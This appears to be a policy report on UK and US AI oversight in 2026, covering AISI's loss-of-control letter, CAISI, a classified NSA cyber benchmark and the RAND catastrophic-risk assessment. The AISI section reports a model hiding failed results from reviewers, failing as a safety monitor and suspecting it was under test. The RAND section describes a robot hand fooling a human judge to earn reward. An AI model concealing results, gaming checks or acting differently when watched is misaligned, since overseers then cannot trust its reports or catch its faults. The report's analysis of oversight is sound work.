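Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government, a think tank, considers the reorganisation a mistake. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, she concedes that DSIT had little clout at first, but argues that it was just recovering from the disruption of its own creation and that Burnham should have given it more backing. Such changes can cost hundreds of millions of pounds in new computer systems, salary adjustments and lost productivity.

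Her main objection is that the government has split related work between departments. DSIT could consider AI together with other new technologies and the government's digital strategy, but three departments now share its work. Narayan has responsibilities in two of them, neither of which runs the Government Digital Service. She also doubts that being at the centre of government guarantees influence, because the digital service struggled to modernise government when it was in the Cabinet Office.

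Dunlop's call for clearer responsibilities also applies to catastrophic risk, although she writes mainly about science policy and the use of AI in government and doesn't discuss AISI. The government has not publicly said who inherited DSIT's AI risk register. The reorganisation also separated AI from telecoms, which went to the culture department. Stopping an escaped AI agent might mean cutting network connections, so two departments would now have to coordinate a response that DSIT could have led alone.

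Nor did the move end the conflict between promoting AI and assessing its dangers. DSIT did both, and the OPMC now does too.

### The letter and its evidence

Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, and Nate Burnikell, its director of research, gave the warning in a four-page letter dated Sunday 29 November, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

The directors pointed out that AI companies already use AI to build their next models. If this continues, AI systems might eventually improve themselves with little or no human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The directors wrote that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters report. They also wrote that nobody knows how to make a model act reliably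 as its developers intend. They worried that people could hand over more and more of the work to systems they can't fully trust, while having less time to check each new one.

The evidence for the first part of the argument came from the companies, according to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI valued its use of research agents in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

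Both figures suggest that companies rapidly gave AI more of their research, but neither measures how much faster the research went. OpenAI's figure measures the agents' work by its price, and an expensive agent may produce little of value. Anthropic's depends on what the company counts as "led". The share also can't keep growing at that rate, since two more doublings would take it past 100%. Even if AI led all of a company's research, experiments that take weeks to run or a shortage of computing power could still limit progress.

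The directors could use their own tests for the second part. Faisal reports that AISI found OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hiding failed results from reviewers. The institute also had the model review transcripts containing known safety violations. The model missed violations in 19% of them, and in 51% when it could also read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

The second figure is more worrying, because developers often have one model monitor another, and extra information ought to help the monitor. Perhaps the written reasoning contained plausible excuses that the monitor accepted. If so, giving monitors more information might cause them to miss more bad behaviour. In 85% of runs, the model also suspected that it was being tested, which makes any good behaviour in those runs less reassuring.

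Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reports that the directors also cited AISI's estimates of how quickly the length of cyber tasks that models can complete is doubling. They wrote that the strongest models released since February had improved even faster than the latest estimate. This is the best-measured trend in the letter, but it concerns what models can do when told to attack, not whether people can keep them under control.

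### Confidence and late proof

De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain," that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, according to Self (2026), in *Burnham*. They give no probability or date in the passages quoted in news reports.

They were firmer about safety methods, writing that "there is no reliable evidence" that current techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. That claim is easier to defend than a forecast because it describes what researchers know today, and it doesn't imply that the techniques will fail.

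Their most important point for governments may be the warning, quoted by Self, that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way". One likely reason is that the early signs would appear inside the companies, in the work of models that outsiders haven't seen. AISI had to rely on self-reported figures for the companies' internal research.

If the directors are right, a government that waits for proof will start planning too late. Planners could write a scenario for recursive self-improvement now, as they have for a pandemic from an unknown pathogen, and decide what evidence would make them act. For example, they might require a company to tell the government when AI leads more than a set share of its research.

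### Five days in Westminster

On Monday 30 November, the day after the letter's date, Burnham appeared before the Commons Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of the other select committees. He quoted the directors' conclusion, including the words "highly uncertain", and said the world was nearing "a dangerous tipping point". He also said that it was not "all doom" and that he did not wish to be alarmist.

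The government published the letter that afternoon at Prime Minister Burnham's request. That evening, he also wrote to the MPs on the Liaison Committee (*PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI*, 2026).

Burnham announced that he will chair a Cabinet committee on AI, a group of ministers who can take decisions on behalf of the whole government. The committee will try to take advantage of AI's opportunities while managing it safely, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Ministers on a resilience sub-committee of the National Security Council already oversee the national risk assessment, and Number 10 did not explain how the two groups would divide responsibility for an AI emergency.

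He also promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI during the UK's presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. He wants other governments to agree on four principles:

- People can control AI, notice when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

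AISI is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

Some of this began before the letter. On 22 September, more than two months earlier, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported Burnham's plan for a G20 agreement. That month he was also asked in the Commons about Anthropic's refusal to share a model with AISI. The questions followed a warning from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI could threaten human survival within ten years at more than 10%, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Burnham discussed the pace of progress with the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on Saturday 28 November, the day before the date on the letter.

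A cyber attack in the last week of November added to the pressure by forcing services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline. Burnham told the committee that the speed and nature of the attack pointed to the use of AI tools, although investigations were continuing. He ordered an investigation and a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. The government would probably have taken these measures in response to the attack even without the letter.

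The Prime Minister's Office pointed to another £500 million already in the Budget for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. It did not say how much of this would go to AISI.

The letter's clearest contribution was to give Burnham a published official judgement on loss of control he could quote to MPs and foreign governments. A few months earlier, ministers had been reluctant even to say whether the National Risk Register would include the subject.

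### Prospects for the compact

The compact faces opposition from the US, the country with the most influence over frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, reported in September that the US government would press G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. Burnham's principles may not require a new body, since existing institutes could do the independent checks. He has offered AISI's expertise to other countries, which the US may find easier to accept than a new international inspectorate.

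The first reactions were cautious. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, written for the think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) argues that the UK can lead on safeguards against loss of control but needs the support of the United States and China. On 4 December, Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico report, described American reservations, internal disagreements and very tight deadlines. The G20 leaders will not meet under the British presidency until November 2027, and Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait that long.

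The government intends to seek international agreement before introducing AI legislation at home, despite pressure from Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). AISI is therefore likely to remain without statutory powers for some time.

### The missing link to the risk register

AISI's warning reached the Prime Minister and Parliament within about a day, but there is no public sign that it has changed a risk register. The Prime Minister's Office listed the new committee, the compact and the cyber measures, but no new register entry on loss of control and no lead department for it. Loss of control, which Burnham warned Parliament about, is missing from both the public register and the Chronic Risks Analysis.

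Less than a week has passed, which is too little time to draw firm conclusions. Officials could be revising the classified assessment or the unpublished AI risk register now.

The letter would be hard to turn into a register entry in any case, because De Zoete and Burnikell described a trend that might lead to many different emergencies. It would be much easier to use the NCSC's recent warning, reported by The Straits Times, that Britain should prepare for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years. That warning describes an event and a period, so a department would know what it was estimating.

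A letter to the Prime Minister is useful because it can be less specific than a register entry. It can raise a concern within a day, even if no one has scored the risk or been made responsible for it. But its effect depends on his attention, whereas a register entry would oblige a department to keep preparing after ministers had moved on.

### Independence

Closeness to the Prime Minister could make AISI less willing to give him unwelcome news. The institute now belongs to an office that exists to carry out his priorities. It is also drafting standards for an agreement he wants other countries to sign, which gives it a stake in that policy's success. AISI's scientists might then find it awkward to report that a company had failed their tests if the agreement needed that company's support.

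The letter is only weak evidence that AISI can resist such pressure. AISI's directors wrote bluntly about the limits of safety techniques and were open about their uncertainty. But Burnham had already decided to seek an international agreement, and their warning supported his case. He also chose to publish the letter, which the public might otherwise never have known existed.

There are similar worries in the United States. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at AISI's counterpart in the Commerce Department had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The British arrangement is at least public. An informal reporting line is harder for a legislature to examine because no document sets out who may give instructions.

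Parliament has had trouble examining AISI as well. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in a letter to de Zoete on 7 September that its July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The summer break and the reorganisation may explain the delay. Select committees are among the few outsiders who can question the institute's staff in public, and their scrutiny matters more now that the institute works so close to Number 10.

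Distance from ministers might also make it harder for the institute to get them to negotiate for access to new models, as they did in the autumn. Without models to test, its independence would be of little use.

Parliament could protect AISI's judgement without moving the institute again by passing a law that requires it to publish its main findings on a fixed schedule, with sensitive details removed. Ministers then couldn't choose which warnings became public. This would matter most if AISI found a serious fault in a model that the AI Taskforce, which is also in the OPMC, was about to introduce across public services.

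## The United States: civilian testing at Commerce and classified testing at the NSA

AISI published far more of its work in 2026 than in earlier years, but its American counterpart at the Commerce Department stopped publishing in June. That month, President Donald Trump ordered a secret test of how well AI models can hack. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's classified networks, sets the danger threshold for that test. Civilian scientists at the Commerce Department still examine models for a wider range of dangers.

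### The civilian center

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards and measurement methods. Like AISI, the institute could not make companies hand over models. It relied on agreements, and signed the first two with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. These gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover every frontier developer. According to NIST, the institute's early work included a joint pre-deployment test with its British counterpart.

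In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). This removed "safety" from its name, four months after the UK made the same change to its own institute's name. Lutnick made CAISI the AI industry's main point of contact in government and asked it to develop voluntary standards, compare American models with foreign ones, and lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons.

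The split between unclassified and classified testing predates that remit. In a national security memorandum of October 2024, President Joe Biden assigned voluntary, unclassified tests to the civilian institute, told the NSA to develop classified tests of cyber threats, and assigned nuclear and radiological risks to the Energy Department. A month later the institute set up a task force, TRAINS, to test models together with the defence and energy departments, among others. No single agency has the expertise to do all of this. For example, the Energy Department's laboratories design nuclear weapons, and a civilian tester would struggle to write good test questions on that subject from public sources.

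On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced pre-deployment testing agreements with three more developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). Including Anthropic and OpenAI, this brought the total to at least five.

It has done this with little money and unstable leadership. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. By mid-October the center had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. Most documents about its work still call it CAISI.

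### A chemistry test with published numbers

The company Scale AI developed DualChem, a chemistry exam for AI models, with CAISI and published it in October 2026. The exam asks about chemistry that has both harmless and dangerous uses. Someone who asks how to synthesise a protein could use the same process to make a useful material or a harmful one. Earlier tests mostly used openly harmful requests, which are easier for a model to recognise.

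Experts selected 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them. Scale then tested about 30 frontier models on the questions. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that models generally answered about half correctly. The best model answered about 67% correctly.

A score of 67% is difficult to interpret without knowing how chemists would do on the same exam. DualChem tests only models, so it doesn't measure uplift, although Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, said the team wanted to learn how much a novice could gain from a model.

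Models often recognised that a question was dual-use and answered it anyway. The researchers had expected them to refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, but found no such pattern. The models also rated the seriousness of questions considerably differently from the experts. Answering an ambiguous question isn't necessarily a failure, because most people who ask about protein synthesis have a good reason to. But a model that can't tell high-risk questions from low-risk ones has no sound basis for deciding when to refuse, and a government would want to know that before relying on the model's safeguards.

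CAISI and Scale worked under a research agreement announced in February 2025. The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale built the test. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, said that analysing the results and making policy were the government's job. Scale released the scores but kept the questions private so that developers can't train models on them.

### How CAISI's own reports stopped

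On 9 June 2026 The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies put Trump's new executive order into effect. Gizmodo's summary of the article, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, names the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. The Journal's sources expected CAISI to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies.

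Later evidence supports the report. A White House spokeswoman did not deny it, telling the Journal only that numerous agencies were contributing to the President's AI agenda. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, responded to the story on 26 June with a letter asking Cairncross and the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Budd 2026, *CAISI Letter*). In August other members of Congress began to ask why the reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press independently reported that the center no longer published its research.

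The reason for the instruction is less certain. The Journal linked it to fears that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyber attacks or develop biological weapons. Those fears would justify cutting sensitive details from a report on an unreleased model, but they are a much weaker reason to withhold reports on models that anyone can already download. CAISI had published two evaluations of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models, in September 2025 and May 2026, and Budd praised its work on DeepSeek for warning businesses about security flaws.

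Rivalry between departments may also have contributed. The Journal called the executive order a win for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and reported that some officials thought the order assigned a new group to do work that CAISI was already doing.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Most of it concerns cyber defence, but section 3 covers testing of frontier AI. The full text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), doesn't name CAISI. The order gave the agencies 60 days to build a benchmark (a standard set of tests) and a framework for working with developers.

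| Task | Who is responsible | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Build the classified benchmark and design the voluntary framework | Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and NIST |
| Determine what counts as a covered frontier model | the NSA director | the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the CISA director and other defence officials as appropriate |

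CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps protect civilian networks. NIST, the government's measurement specialist, appears in the first row of the table but not the second, so it has a say in how to build the test but isn't guaranteed a say in which result makes a model dangerous.

The benchmark covers "advanced cyber capabilities" and nothing else. The tests might resemble AISI's practice networks, but the order gives no description of them.

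The next step is to set the threshold of cyber capability above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The wording leaves some doubt about how much the NSA director, General Joshua Rudd, decides. The agencies must determine "the threshold at which an AI model should be designated" as covered, and "such a determination" belongs to him. Read strictly, this means he sets the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean that he also rules on each model. That reading seems more workable, since few people outside his agency could apply a secret standard. Budd's letter gives a third interpretation, in which the agencies set the threshold together and Rudd decides when to share the results.

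A developer can then ask the government whether a model it is still building would be covered. The developer has to raise the question itself, and it may not know the standard, because officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the planned date of its release to "other trusted partners", organisations that get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The public release could come later still, although several news reports described the 30 days as the month before public release. An earlier draft of the order asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer that offered three days would still satisfy the wording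 of the order, unless the framework is stricter.

Thirty days is plenty for automated cyber tests like AISI's, which can finish within hours. That is little time for a study with human participants, and it may be too little for utilities and hospitals to fix the weaknesses that a new model exposes.

The government and the developer choose the trusted partners together. In a separate part of the order, Trump told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA and others to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. The NSA's results could be useful there, but the order doesn't require anyone to send them.

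Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. A developer can therefore decline to take part, and the NSA can't use this section to block a release even if it finds a model alarming. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers stay out, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks.

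But the limit applies only to section 3, and the government has other powers. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in the same month the government placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took both models off the market, and then worked with the company on their security before they became available. Developers deciding whether to volunteer a model would presumably consider that the government could use these other powers against them if they refuse.

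### A framework only participants can read

The agencies met their deadline. On 3 August an official confirmed that the framework was final, but the official would not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day the White House briefed a larger group of companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

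The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold, but not the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quoted an official who said that although the framework's details were unclassified, the government would not necessarily "broadcast them to everyone". A day later, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

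Keeping the framework private affects competition as well as safety. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that people familiar with the plans expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way, which would favour companies that had been through one. Companies outside the briefing would have to decide whether to join without having read the rules. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes complaints from smaller laboratories and critics' fear that the government was quietly choosing who would get a head start.

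The NSA wanted access to all AI models, while the order provides for access only to covered models. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported on 27 August that the agency had taken a key role in the testing programme, though its deputy director wouldn't name the companies taking part. A practical argument for wider access is that the NSA can't reliably tell which models are covered until it has tested them.

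### The September order and the industry accord

On 29 September Trump signed another executive order and, with the heads of several AI companies, a voluntary accord. The order mostly changes terminology. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), it replaces the term "artificial intelligence", and Stanciuc reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026) that agencies must use "super intelligence" instead. Trump's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition. The definition could matter more than the new name, because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability. A law that used the word for ordinary software would make it harder to write rules for the most dangerous systems.

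Leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the accord. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the companies promised strong internal controls, an independent external auditor to check whether the controls work, and a board committee to study the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The text leaves open whether these steps will later become law.

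An outside auditor examines whether a company follows its own procedures, while the benchmark measures what a model can do. An audit therefore wouldn't provide the independent check that the NSA's test lacks. A company could pass its audit and still release a model that is very good at hacking. The auditor also reports to the company's board, and the promises Rugaber and colleagues describe don't include a report to the NSA or CAISI. Some of the companies were already taking steps of this kind.

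Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that the government should put "so much faith in self-policing", but his colleague Shri Narayanan thought the accord balanced regulation with room for innovation. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the Vice President praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. By early November the White House still hadn't said how it would monitor whether the companies kept their promises.

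### CAISI and the NSA by December

The June order and a series of less formal decisions about CAISI had already changed who tests models, and neither document of 29 September changed that again.

| | CAISI | The NSA under the June order |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | cyber, biology and chemistry | advanced cyber capability |
| Source of access | agreements with individual developers | a voluntary framework |
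| Use of a result | advice to officials and developers | deciding whether a model is covered |
| Public reports | none since June 2026 | none required |

The NSA can now put a model in an official category, a formal power that CAISI never had. CAISI still has its agreements but no longer publishes reports. It also has some role in the new framework, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), but the framework is private, so outsiders don't know what that role is.

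The White House has taken closer control of CAISI. In October, Reuters relayed a report by The Information about a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the center six months earlier, around the time its new director was dismissed. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

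Critics fear that political staff might soften findings to please the industry. Supporters of the change hope it will bring the center more influence and perhaps more money. Both could be right, as with AISI's move to the Cabinet Office. But AISI still publishes its results, so outsiders have some way to notice if its judgements become more lenient.

In October, Trump also put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of coordination as his "AI czar". According to the White House's November statement, Trump has since established a "Super Intelligence Force" and commissioned a report on risks from his council of science advisers. Nothing appears to have changed publicly since then. At the start of December, CAISI had no permanent director or public reports, and the NSA's threshold remained secret.

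### What needs to be secret

Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. A developer that knows the test questions can train its model to do well or badly on them. The NSA can also build tests from intelligence that civilian scientists may never see. For example, if it learned that a foreign group was breaking into power companies through one type of equipment, it could put that equipment in a practice network and test whether a model finds the same way in. If the NSA published that test, the group would learn that the agency knew its method.

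These arguments apply to the contents of the test, but they are weaker for the threshold, since OpenAI and Meta publicly describe their own, and they hardly apply to the confidentiality rules or the criteria for choosing trusted partners. Yet the White House has kept all of these private. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that the public would not learn the criteria, the trusted partners or the reasoning behind any result.

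The NSA could publish scores without revealing its tests. AISI withholds the details of its most sensitive work but still reports how often a model succeeds, and Scale did much the same with DualChem. Public results also help people find mistakes. Readers could slightly discount GPT-6.2 Astra's success on AISI's hardest network because they knew of the setup error. A similar error in the NSA's benchmark might put a harmless model over the threshold. If the benchmark were instead too hard, because it included a practice network that no model could solve, a dangerous model might stay under the threshold, and very few people could notice.

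Mingyan Liu, who wrote the Federation of American Scientists' critique, is most concerned that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. No outside expert checks either decision. The order requires the director to consult other officials, and a developer would have good reason to challenge a designation it thought was wrong. But wrongly clearing a model is the most dangerous kind of error, and nobody in the process has an interest in correcting it, since the model's developer is unlikely to complain.

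The NSA also has its own uses for powerful models. Three days after the June order, Trump signed memorandum NSPM-11, which calls for making the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". The NSA breaks into foreign networks, so it may well want the same abilities that its benchmark is supposed to flag as dangerous. There's no evidence that this has affected a decision. The June order requires restrictions on how the government uses the models it receives, but the framework that should contain them is not public.

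The Congressional Research Service notes that storing sensitive information about many companies' models in federal systems also creates a target for attackers. The NSA has lost secrets before, including hacking tools used in the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks.

### What a cyber threshold misses

A model that is mediocre at hacking could still help a novice produce a pathogen. It would not count as a covered frontier model, so the framework's request for early access would not apply to its developer. CAISI could test the model for biological risks if it had its own agreement with the developer, but its budget is about an eighth of AISI's, and the public would not see the result.

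Loss of control fits even less well, because testers would need to watch how an agent behaves on tasks that don't call for an attack. CAISI might be the natural place for this work, but loss of control is not one of its main subjects.

It was reasonable for the government to start with cyber, because the tests are fast and mostly automatic and the order's main purpose was to protect networks. It would be a problem if officials began to treat "not covered" as "not dangerous". The "covered" label, like any capability label, also doesn't measure likelihood or harm, so a risk assessor still has to work those out.

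Section 3 doesn't require the NSA to send its findings to anyone who compares national risks, such as the officials responsible for the catastrophic risk assessment that Congress required in 2022. Clayton is better placed than most to connect the findings with that work, because his office publishes the intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment and he now coordinates federal AI policy. If the benchmark has changed the government's view of cyber risk, the next annual threat assessment is one of the few places where the public might see the change.

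### Independent assessors

The Federation of American Scientists proposes keeping the classified benchmark but having someone other than the NSA assess models against it. The Defense Department would choose assessors from among the federally funded research and development centers, institutions that do technical work for the government under long-term agreements. Candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure facilities and experience in AI and cyber security. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do under FedRAMP, the government's programme for authorising cloud services.

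This would make the assessors independent of the AI companies, but not as independent of the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department. A laboratory that relies on the department for contracts might hesitate to say that the NSA had set the threshold badly. It could still repeat the tests and discover a broken practice network, which would be a real improvement at modest cost. The extra step would use up some of the 30 days, and it would not by itself give the public any information or extend the benchmark to biology.

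The Federation of American Scientists also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. That would help hospitals and utilities find out whether they qualify, and it might help AISI too. In August, Axios reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner, and the UK did not answer its questions. In September, AISI was struggling to get new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that had not yet agreed its list of partners with Washington would have had a reason to delay giving AISI its models, but nobody has shown that the American framework caused the dispute.

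## The United States: the 2022 law on assessing global catastrophic risk

In December 2022, Congress gave the Department of Homeland Security the job of assessing how the danger from AI compares with the danger from a pandemic or a nuclear war. The NSA and CAISI test AI models, but neither has to make that comparison. RAND carried out the first assessment for the department and published it in 2024. The law doesn't require another until December 2033.

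### What the Act requires

Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of its annual defence bill, and the text is now in Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code. The Act defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and existential risk as the potential for human extinction. It does not mention AI by name, but its six examples of such threats include intentional or accidental threats from "emerging technologies". The other five are severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, and sudden and severe climate change.

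The law assigns the duties to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the part of the department that leads federal disaster relief.

| Duty | Who must do it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Report an assessment to four committees of Congress | the Secretary, with FEMA | 23 December 2023, then every ten years |
| Add a strategy for catastrophes to federal emergency plans | the Secretary, with FEMA | none |
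| Lead an exercise to test the strategy | the head of FEMA | one year after the strategy is in the plans |
| Report to Congress on the strategy and the exercise | the Secretary, with FEMA | one year after the exercise |

The second row has no deadline, which weakens the two deadlines below it. If the department never writes the strategy, FEMA's deadline for the exercise never arrives.

The report must include experts' estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with separate estimates of likelihood and consequences. For individual threats, the U.S. Code requires numbers only "where reasonably feasible and credible". The Secretary must also forecast whether the risk will rise or fall over ten years, and explain what prevents the department from assessing it better.

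The strategy is for survival after the event and has to cover basic needs such as food, water, shelter and health care. Under the U.S. Code, planners must assume that critical infrastructure has failed, that state and local governments are largely unable to function, and that the armed forces can't help much. The strategy belongs in the Federal Interagency Operational Plans. According to FEMA's *Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan*, these plans guide federal agencies after incidents that need a joint response. Such a strategy would also be useful after an AI disaster.

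### How RAND assessed AI

Homeland Security's science directorate and FEMA assigned the assessment to a research centre that RAND runs for the department. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) took "emerging technologies" to mean AI and covered synthetic biology under pandemics. RAND announced the result in a newsletter, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), on 31 October 2024, ten months after the statutory deadline. The department may have reported to Congress separately, and RAND's findings don't necessarily represent the department's official view.

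The researchers reviewed unclassified literature and did no testing of their own. They searched databases on 11 September 2023 for work published since 2013. In one large academic database, the search for AI returned 88 papers, compared with 178 for asteroids and 251 for climate change. They also used some later documents, including President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI.

Their conclusions about likelihood differ greatly in precision:

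| Threat | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Supervolcano | about once in 15,000 years | clear scientific evidence that such eruptions happen |
| Asteroid 3 km across | about once in 10 million years | geological record and astronomical observation |
| Warming above 4°C | less than 1% | good for the near term, weaker for later decades |
| Nuclear war this century | published estimates from negligible to over 80% | direct effects well understood |
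| Pandemic | natural pandemics will become more frequent | strong for natural ones, weak for engineered ones |
| AI catastrophe | "deeply uncertain" | little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling |

The 30-year figure that Congress wanted is easy to calculate for a supervolcano. An annual chance of 1 in 15,000 comes to about 0.2% over 30 years. No such calculation is possible for AI. Willis and colleagues used "deep uncertainty" to mean that analysts don't know, or can't agree on, how the causes fit together, what probabilities to use or how to value the possible outcomes.

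The RAND team reported estimates from surveys of machine learning researchers, treating them as evidence of what researchers believe rather than as measurements of the risk. In a 2022 survey of 559 researchers, the median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%. Similar surveys in 2016 and 2019 gave 5% and 2%.

RAND's main findings don't include a combined risk estimate for all the threats, although the Act requires one. The researchers chose not to build the assessment around probabilities because, for new or poorly understood risks, they would have had little confidence in a number from any source, including a structured survey of experts. They also thought that ranking such different threats by probability would hide more than it revealed. They preferred to describe how each catastrophe might unfold and where people could intervene.

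This is a reasonable way to plan, but it gave Congress no basis for dividing money between threats. Even a very wide range, marked as low confidence, would have helped.

The absence of a number is also easy to misread. The researchers warned in a footnote that low confidence doesn't mean low probability. Yet they wrote that there was "no compelling evidence" that AI systems could take power from humans within 30 years, and called such scenarios thought exercises. Readers might take that as a forecast that it won't happen, which the researchers' evidence could not support either.

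The report is not entirely consistent about the trend in AI risk. Its key findings state that uncertainty about AI makes it difficult to judge changes in the risk with any confidence, but one of its tables lists the risk as increasing.

### Why RAND treated AI as something that worsens other hazards

AI has no physical effect of its own, unlike an asteroid or a virus, so Willis and colleagues compared it to petrol poured on a fire. They expected most of the harm from AI to come through dangers that already exist.

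The RAND team described two ways this could happen. In one, somebody uses AI to cause a catastrophe. The team cited a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed the goal of a drug-discovery AI system to reward toxicity and had it propose molecules for chemical weapons. One of those researchers said that anyone with some programming skill could repeat the work using free software and public data. But making the molecules takes equipment and practical skill, which the RAND team regarded as a real barrier.

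In the other, an AI system in an important role pursues the wrong goal or fails in unfamiliar conditions. Their example of a wrong goal is a robot hand trained to grab a ball, with a human judging success on camera. The robot learned to hover its hand between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grab and earned the same reward. In a military warning system, a faulty AI tool could report a nuclear attack that wasn't happening, and a leader might retaliate. The researchers thought this kind of error much more likely than an AI system launching a weapon by itself.

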